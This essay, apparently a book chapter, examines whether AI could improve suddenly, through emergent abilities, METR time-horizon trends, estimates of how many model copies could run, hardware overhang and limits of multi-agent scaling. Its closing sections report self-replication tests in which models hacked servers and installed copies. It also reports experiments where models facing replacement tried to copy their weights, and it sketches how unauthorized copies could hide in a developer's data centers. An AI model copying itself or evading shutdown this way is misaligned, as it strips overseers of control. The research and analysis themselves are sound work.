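### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

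In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, seemed to provide evidence of jumps within AI. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding three-digit numbers, and more parameters and training barely helped until the largest versions began to get the sums right.

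In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden rise came largely from the scoring. Many of the tests gave a point only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with the same probability, and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is then that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

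| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but the right column stays almost flat until the model gets about 70% of the parts right, then rises rapidly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough score.

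Wei's group had already noticed that on some of the tests, smaller models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers well before their scores rose. The choice of scoring method does not explain every case, however. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model had become good enough at predicting text, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

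Pass-or-fail scores are also justified because many real tasks are pass-or-fail. A proof with one false step proves nothing, and an attack on a computer system fails if it gets through only nine of ten defenses. The pass-or-fail score is the one that matters to someone who has to deal with the consequences. Partial credit makes the change easier to predict, but the change can still be sudden.

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. A system that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has about an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the system can complete at the same odds, so modest gains in reliability could turn a useful assistant into one that can work alone for days.

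### The record up to late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

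The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) describes its growth from 2019 to 2025 as smooth, doubling about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the doubling time fell to about 135 days without any very large jumps, even though companies had trained several models at a much larger scale than before. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

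The curve is therefore smooth but getting steeper, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress inside one company. The steeper the curve, the less warning there is. If the latest doubling time held, models would go from 27 hours to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. That would be extremely fast, but anyone following the chart would expect it.

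The chart has weaknesses as a warning system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to leap from 2 minutes to 30 without having improved much.

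The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could not be checked in the analysis and might change the doubling time as well.

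Scores on narrower tests have risen more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to two posts by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

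The jump in scores doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped. The test's designers look for puzzles that people can solve and current AI can't, so the first scores are bound to be low, and a few results over eight months can't show how ability changed between them. There was also some warning, because AI had nearly solved the previous version of the test, which had once been hard. Astra scored 100% when it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the right software around a model can bring out much more ability than the standard test shows. This is a small, real example of a missing part completing a system.

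The clearest case of a jump is in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to check the company's claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

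The gain in finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations reported far more serious flaws than in a typical month of 2025, but they were also spending far more to find them. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Seven months would be too short to count in the AI Impacts study, but it is almost two doublings at the pace of METR's chart. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model was not a break in the trend after adjusting for its greater size and the time that had passed. But he thought that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself, and that AI had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity.

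A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would expect. Epoch AI explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while the version that the selected organizations received in April was much better. But the early version was internal. Such a warning reaches the developer first and helps everyone else only if the developer notices it and tells them.

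This evidence does not look like one machine overtaking people at everything at once. Some abilities have improved very quickly, while METR's broader measure has followed a smooth, steepening curve. AI also remains much worse than people at some of the work that a self-improvement loop requires. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

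The result on designing evaluations is only partly reassuring. Each design was scored as either useful or not, so a total of zero does not show whether the designs were hopeless or nearly good enough. If judgment is the main thing AI still lacks as a researcher, a modest improvement in it could have a large effect. Progress in judgment is also harder to measure than progress in coding or mathematics.

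## What copying adds and how many copies could run

A developer that fixed a weakness in a model's judgment could fix it in every copy at once by replacing the old weights. When one surgeon masters a new operation, by contrast, every other surgeon still has to learn it, and a hospital in the next town may wait years for someone who can perform it.

### Why software minds multiply so easily

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), a computer scientist who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, expected copying a software mind to be as cheap as copying any other software, unless copyright law or deliberate copy protection interfered. He counted only the costs of developing the mind, the memory to store it and the compute to run it.

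Each copy has all of the original's skills from the moment it starts. A thousand copies of a model that can design chips are all equally good at it, unlike a thousand human chip designers.

The copies can also work in parallel, on a thousand separate problems or on a thousand approaches to the same one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes this in his definition of powerful AI. He describes millions of copies that can act independently or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

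Sharing what the copies learn takes more effort. A current model's weights don't normally change while it works. What a copy learns during a job is in its context, the text it is working with, and is lost afterward unless someone saves it. The simplest remedy is a file of notes that other copies can read. A more thorough one is to collect records of many copies' work, train the model further on the successful ones, and then update the weights of every copy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) suggests that millions of AI workers that pooled their experience could pick up missing skills very quickly. They would need the pooled experience because current models learn much less from each example than a person does.

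Using a model saves a lot of money on jobs it can already do. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10.

### What a copy needs besides the file

A model's file does no work until a computer runs it, but copying the file can be quick. For example, an imaginary model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. That is 16 trillion bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second could transfer the file in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

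Running the model is much harder than moving it. A person could carry the whole model out of a building in a coat pocket and have nothing at home that could run it properly. To work at a useful speed, the chips must hold the weights in their own fast memory. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the model needs at least 11 of them, and 11 leave only 112 gigabytes for everything else, including the context of each job in progress. The chips also need fast connections to one another, cooling, and roughly a kilowatt of power each, all of which somebody has to buy or rent along with the chips.

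But one copy of the file can do many jobs at once. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips can process tokens from many jobs together each time they read the weights from memory. Suppose the operator uses 16 chips, each capable of 4.5 quadrillion operations a second, and gets useful work out of a tenth of that capacity. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 trillion for this model, so the chips produce about 1,800 tokens a second. If one worker's share is 10 tokens a second, a single copy of the file does the work of 180 workers. Estimates of an AI workforce therefore count the jobs that can run at once, and the rest of this section uses "copies" in that sense.

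### How many copies the training hardware could run

A developer that has just trained a model can use the same hardware to run it. Because training takes so much more computation than running one copy, the hardware can run a great many copies.

A common approximation puts the cost of training at 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A finished model only has to make the prediction, so running it costs 2N operations per token. The number of tokens that the training compute could generate is therefore

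6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

The number of copies that could run on the computing power used to train a model doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. The same amount of compute can generate 60 trillion tokens. Spread over 100 days, about the length of a long training run, that is 600 billion tokens a day, or about 6.9 million a second. This is enough for about 690,000 workers running day and night at 10 tokens a second each. That rate is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI put at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

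Several things would lower the number of copies that could run. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. Epoch AI assumed that chips generating text use only 5% to 30% of their capacity, and on jobs with a very long context, the speed of moving data in and out of memory is often the limit. The copies also need compute to read. A hard problem may take far more tokens than a person's thoughts about it would fill. If the copies do AI research, their experiments would need some of the same chips, and so would the developer's paying customers.

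Other factors would raise the number of copies. Developers own or rent more hardware than one training run uses. They also increasingly train models by having them practice on problems, which adds to the training compute without increasing the compute the finished model needs per token. Engineers can often make a smaller model that performs nearly as well, or store each parameter in less than a byte. A developer that had spent its whole budget on training would probably have little trouble raising more money once it could show investors the model.

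The developer can also run fewer workers at a higher speed. The hardware in the example could run 69,000 workers at ten times the pace, which would suit research where each step depends on the one before. In practice the number or the speed would be somewhat lower, because chips run most efficiently when they process many jobs together.

### Published estimates

The largest well-known figure comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. It assumes a human-level system, built around 2036, that takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The training compute would therefore cover 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year. This estimate is higher than the one in the example above almost entirely because the assumed training run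 is about 4,000 times as large.

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 44% of its total, to run models. That would be enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI checked this range against ChatGPT's output, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, and other uses added a quarter more, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a middle estimate of 19 trillion.

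The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. At the speed of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day would amount to about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a rough figure for the human brain, gave it only about 100,000.

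Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar calculation for AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assumed that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, the average models used when attempting a set of AI research tasks for up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, which they summarize as "at least millions" of top human researchers.

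Much of the disagreement comes from the number of tokens in a day's work. The 600 billion tokens a day in the illustrative example would support very different numbers of workers under each assumption:

| Tokens for one day's work | Where the figure comes from | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought, eight hours | 2.5 million |
| 500,000 | Models' attempts at AI research tasks | 1.2 million |
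| 864,000 | 10 tokens a second, day and night | 690,000 |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, highest figure | 75,000 |

The estimate by Chan and colleagues rests on the large assumption, which they state, that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The models whose tokens they counted were not working at the level of top researchers, and a system that does may need much more computing time. But even if the lower end of the estimate were a hundred times too high, that would still leave 20,000 AI researchers. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 staff in total in 2025.

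Amodei expects the hardware that trains a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, based on the size of the computing clusters that companies planned for about 2027. He also expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people if they never had to wait for anything.

These estimates are for a single moment, and the number of copies would grow. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in their paper for Forethought, estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many copies each year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4% a year at most. They imagine starting with 100,000 copies that match human experts. At 25-fold growth,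 the copies would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 17 months. At 12-fold growth, the rate in their more cautious scenario, it would take about 22 months.

Later measurements support the first of the two trends. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, though, and the figure covers only levels of performance that AI has already reached. Developers have mostly used their gains to build better models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that having fewer but smarter researchers will often be worth more than having more of the same kind.

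### Whether the hardware is already waiting

A large population of copies could appear suddenly only if suitable hardware already existed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Many others would then probably follow the first system quickly. If the software came while the hardware was still very expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a time.

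Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument, made by Vinge and others, that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about that work, Sandberg explained that the timing of AI affects how sudden an explosion would be. If the software is easy to write, AI arrives as soon as the hardware is barely good enough. The first system takes up the largest computer its makers can afford, which leaves no capacity for copies, and the population can grow only as fast as the hardware does.

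If the software is hard to write, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on it, so by the time they succeed, their computers can run many copies at once or a few very fast ones. People who are pessimistic about AI software should therefore expect a late but very sharp explosion, while optimists should expect an earlier, gentler one. Sandberg saw no coherent case for a late, smooth explosion. He thought a sharp one would be more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and the first group to succeed would have a strong incentive to neglect safety.

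Progress since then has not followed either route exactly. Companies improved AI largely by training it on more hardware, so AI and hardware advanced together, and useful systems arrived while chips were scarce. This looks like Sandberg's gentler case, except that he expected the first human-level AI to need most of its makers' hardware just to run, whereas current models need far more compute to train than to run. Even if training a model took all of its developer's hardware, that hardware could run a great many copies once training ended. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point against people who hoped that rapid AI progress would use up the spare hardware.

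*Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers use the term "compute overhang" in several different ways, and recommends asking how much hardware a company could use if it wanted to. By that test, the world's AI data centers count toward the overhang even though they are already busy running models. A data center that runs last year's model can run this year's as soon as its operator loads the new weights. The company gives up whatever the chips were doing before, but it doesn't have to build anything.

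The effect of replacing copies of an old model with a new one depends on what the old model could do. If the new model is only slightly better at a job, replacing millions of copies achieves little. If the old model couldn't do the job at all, the number of AI workers who can do it may go from zero to millions in a few days. A hardware overhang therefore greatly increases the effect of a jump in ability, but it doesn't cause the jump.

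There would be no overhang if the new model were good enough only when it thought for a very long time. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens as the workers in the illustrative example, the training hardware would support about 690 copies, enough to staff a large research department but far too few to amount to a new population. Its developers would have to reduce the compute each copy needs before they could run millions of copies.

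If Anyone Builds It predicts that AI will help reduce the computing power it needs. A system that needed a large share of the world's computers might find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster copies could follow fairly soon. To illustrate the room for improvement, the page compares a modern data center, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data center does many people's work at once. If the 480,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate used a kilowatt each and did the work of 7 million people, they would use about 70 watts per worker, close to the 100 watts a human body uses. The rapid fall in the price of AI is better evidence that models can still become much cheaper to run.

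### Why more minds are not smarter minds

In 1993 Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their houses by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that led to freedom. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like.

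He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of canine life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, but the mind would still be a dog's. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later also used a dog to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. As the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his argument, a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

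Copying and speed give weak superhumanity at most, and Hutter explains why even that may bring less than people expect. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources, and its effect depends on how those resources are used. If they speed up a whole virtual world, including its inhabitants, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside has slowed down. If they are used only to add inhabitants, no individual becomes much smarter, because each still has the same limited computing power. The society as a whole may invent things faster, and it might even become more intelligent. Ant colonies and beehives seem smarter than single insects, but nobody knows whether this continues as the numbers grow. Hutter saw no clear connection between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

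If the resources speed up only the thinker, it has more time to think about each thing it observes. Its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same few observations. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the experiment to finish. In some tasks, performance can already be as good as possible, so a perfect tic-tac-toe player who thinks faster would choose its moves sooner but wouldn't play any better.

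Hutter admits that he can't draw a sharp line between speed and intelligence. Many AI programs, including current models that reason at length before they reply, give better answers when they have more time to compute. Up to a point, a developer can therefore get better thinking from a program by adding compute, whereas Vinge's dog would gain no new insight by thinking faster.

Many copies help most when they can try a problem independently and a computer can recognize the right answer, as in mathematics, where software can check a proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and 500 have a 99% chance. Repeated attempts work badly when nobody can tell which answer is right. They also fail when they aren't independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model has no chance of solving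 a problem, more attempts won't help.

When AI agents cooperate in experiments, the gains from adding more agents soon run out. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with software tools. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests in which groups of agents all used the same model. Performance rose at first as the group grew, then fell. In logical reasoning, adding agents made performance worse. With Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, accuracy was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one, because the agents repeated one another or followed conflicting lines of argument.

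The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, as happens when every agent reads every other agent's messages. Eight agents have 56 one-way connections, and a thousand agents have 999,000. A large company avoids this problem by dividing people into teams, so that most employees never need to talk to each other. AI workers could do the same, but someone would have to divide the work well, and some work can't be divided.

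*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents, with about the same total number of tokens for each system. Beyond three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left for its own thinking. One elaborate arrangement needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports, from a review of other research, that the gains from adding agents can level off or reverse. It attributes this to repeated work, too little variety among the agents and coordination overhead. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book about software projects, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

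These results are weaker evidence against a huge AI workforce than they first appear. The comparison of 260 systems used an average of only 4,800 tokens per trial, about a hundredth of what Chan and colleagues allow for one researcher's day. Four agents had to share those tokens, whereas in the scenario each new copy brings its own compute. The tasks were also small enough for one agent to attempt alone. A research program with thousands of separate experiments would give extra workers much more to do, though each additional researcher may still add less than the one before.

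Greater numbers also don't easily make up for lower quality. In 1999, Kasparov beat "the World" at chess in a game where tens of thousands of people voted on each move, with suggestions from four very strong players. Chan and colleagues suggest that in AI research too, even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

Vinge added in parentheses that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, the result might be quite different. No dog could do the rewiring, but people already design AI systems, so a large population of AIs as good at research as the best people might be able to design a better kind of mind. That mind could be strongly superhuman even if its designers were not.

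## Whether a system could spread copies without its makers

In these workforce estimates, a company decides to run each copy, using chips it owns or rents. In popular versions of the sudden scenario, the computer usually escapes the laboratory and copies itself onto other people's machines. Researchers call it self-replication when a system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help.

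An intelligence explosion doesn't require a system to spread copies without its makers. In the mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe, a developer puts each improved system to work on AI research almost immediately, using hardware the developer already has. Outsiders might see nothing, since companies use these systems internally first. The developer also has the chips, the training data and the results of earlier experiments, so a system that left would leave one of the best places in the world to do AI research.

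Self-replication matters mainly because it affects who can stop the process. A company can switch off the copies in its own data center if it knows about them. A team at Palisade Research points out in a study of AI hacking that once copies are running elsewhere, there is no single place to contain them. People would have to find and disable every copy.

### The comparison with the Slammer worm

Vinge's 2008 argument for a takeoff lasting hours rested partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet in 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open a file. Slammer attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from records of traffic on several networks.

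The worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet of data. Each infected computer sent such packets to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a preliminary report by the same researchers, estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes the growth slowed because the copies were competing for bandwidth. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It spread this way despite two programming mistakes in the code that chose its targets.

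The imaginary two-trillion-parameter model is about five billion times as large as Slammer. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection would take almost two days. But its size alone wouldn't rule out a fast spread. The number of computers infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled only about every 37 minutes, yet it passed 359,000 in a day.

The need for chips is a bigger obstacle. Slammer could run on any computer it infected, but a large AI model needs a group of linked AI chips, which an ordinary database server lacks. The model could spread only to places with enough of these chips, and their owners, who pay a lot for them, have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Its growth would slow when it ran out of chips to capture, as Slammer's did when bandwidth ran short.

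Vinge's analogy holds up only in its contrast between the speed of software and the speed of people. Slammer was unusually easy to recognize and block, and many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could. A patch for the flaw had been available since the previous summer, but tens of thousands of computers still didn't have it. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defenses could stop a worm this fast.

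An AI could therefore write a small worm that takes over thousands of ordinary computers in minutes. This might help it steal money or disrupt a country's services, but those computers couldn't run a large model. Slammer could infect only computers with one particular flaw, but an AI that can find new flaws could keep adding targets.

### When a population of copies would grow

An independent copy, meaning a whole installation, has to pay for its chips or steal them. The number of such copies grows only while they gain enough income or hardware to cover their running costs and more than replace the ones that people shut down.

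Suppose there are 100 copies. Each rents its chips for $20,000 a month and earns $26,000 from work it finds online. Together they have $600,000 left over, enough to pay the first month's rent for 30 more. If cloud companies and the police shut down 20 copies in the same month, the population grows from 100 to 110. As a formula, the monthly growth rate is

(income − running cost) ÷ cost of starting a copy − share shut down,

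or (26,000 − 20,000) ÷ 20,000 − 0.20 = 0.10.

At 10% growth a month, the population doubles in a little over seven months. If the authorities shut down 40 copies a month instead of 20, the population falls to 90 in the first month and keeps shrinking at the same rate. If each copy earns only $19,000, the population can't cover its rent even when nobody is looking for it.

Copies that run on stolen hardware pay no rent, so their spread depends on how many new installations each one sets up before someone shuts it down. If a copy lasts 20 days on average and captures suitable hardware every 10 days, it leaves an average of two successors and the population grows. If it lasts only 8 days, it leaves an average of 0.8, so 100 copies are replaced by 80, and those by 64.

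Honest work might not support a growing population for long. The copies would compete with the developer's own copies of the same model, which run in efficient data centers and don't have to hide. Prices would probably fall as well. If the price of the copies' work fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of AI performance has, the $26,000 would drop below $20,000 in about five weeks, so the cost of running the copies would have to fall nearly as fast. Crime might pay better for longer, because honest competitors don't drive down the income from fraud.

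Even the growing population in this example would only triple in a year, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated 25-fold growth for copies that companies choose to run. A small population that survived without growing could still do serious harm, but copies spreading on their own would be slow to build up a research workforce.

### What the tests have found

Most tests of self-replication measure whether a system can copy itself when told to. The best-known early results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the local device, in ten trials each. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy that could do everything the original could. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama model five times.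 In one failed trial, a system shut down the process running its own model.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger study of 32 systems. Eleven copied themselves at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in 70% of its trials. Some of the successful models were small enough to run on a good personal computer. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list, so the systems had to identify what was missing.

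These tests left out most of what makes independent spread difficult. In the larger study, the original and the copy ran in separate software environments on one physical server. The researchers supplied the access credentials and the hardware, and nobody was trying to stop the system. It had to install a complicated program on a machine it was allowed to use, which takes skill, but many technicians can do it. An ordinary computer virus could also carry a model's file, so copying the file doesn't show that the model is good at spreading. With only ten trials, five successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

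Pan and colleagues do, however, offer a reasonable explanation for the failures in earlier tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models failed at important parts of the task, even though those models did better on many general tests than the ones Pan's group used. Pan's group attributed the difference to their own software around the model, which made it plan several steps ahead. A failed test may therefore show only that the testers' setup didn't bring out the model's full ability.

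RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers more of the process. The evaluations test whether a model can obtain weights, obtain computing power, install a copy on it and keep the copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and renting computers from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the computers.

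The institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also tests the steps separately, while a system would have to complete all of them to copy itself. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but in the real world a failed attempt may alert someone.

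In May 2026 the Palisade team published a test that joins breaking into a computer and installing a copy there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told each model to break into a server and leave a working AI system on it. The server had suitable chips, one easy flaw and no defenses. The results leave out runs in which the model refused:

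| Model | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

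Pass-or-fail scoring may exaggerate how sudden the rise from 16% to 81% in three months was, because a run counted as a success only if it reached the last of eight milestones.

Installing the copy was often harder than breaking in. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of its attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained control in 36% of its attempts and never produced a copy. Models were also weaker at the later stages in RepliBench.

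The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights are on their companies' servers, out of the models' reach. To spread its own copies, a closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, which the researchers didn't test. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, which anyone can download.

Some of the copies went on to make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to the smaller Qwen model on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy, which did the same to the third, and that copy did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. That is far slower than Slammer but close to the pace of Code Red. This model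 needs only a single data-center chip, so it could run in many more places than the largest models can.

The demonstration shows that a chain of copies is possible, but it doesn't show that the number of copies would grow. In separate trials, the larger Qwen model succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 break-in attempts before being caught just to replace itself, and real targets usually have better defenses and no AI chips. But the test did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

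Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI going out of control on its own. The two dangers overlap, since a criminal could deliberately release a self-replicating system, which would then need no motive of its own to spread.

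Two of the leading companies no longer delay a release because of high scores on such tests alone. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from the relevant thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Unauthorized copies on the developer's own computers

A system that can copy itself won't necessarily try to do so without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try, but in circumstances that gave them a reason to. In one, researchers told models that they were about to be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to another server. Such experiments show that models can attempt this under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

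A system that tried to copy itself might not need to leave the developer's data centers, which already hold the weights and the chips. Making an unauthorized copy there would not require a long transfer over the internet, or finding and renting hardware. The system would mainly need access to the weights, or to a service that runs them, and a way to avoid notice.

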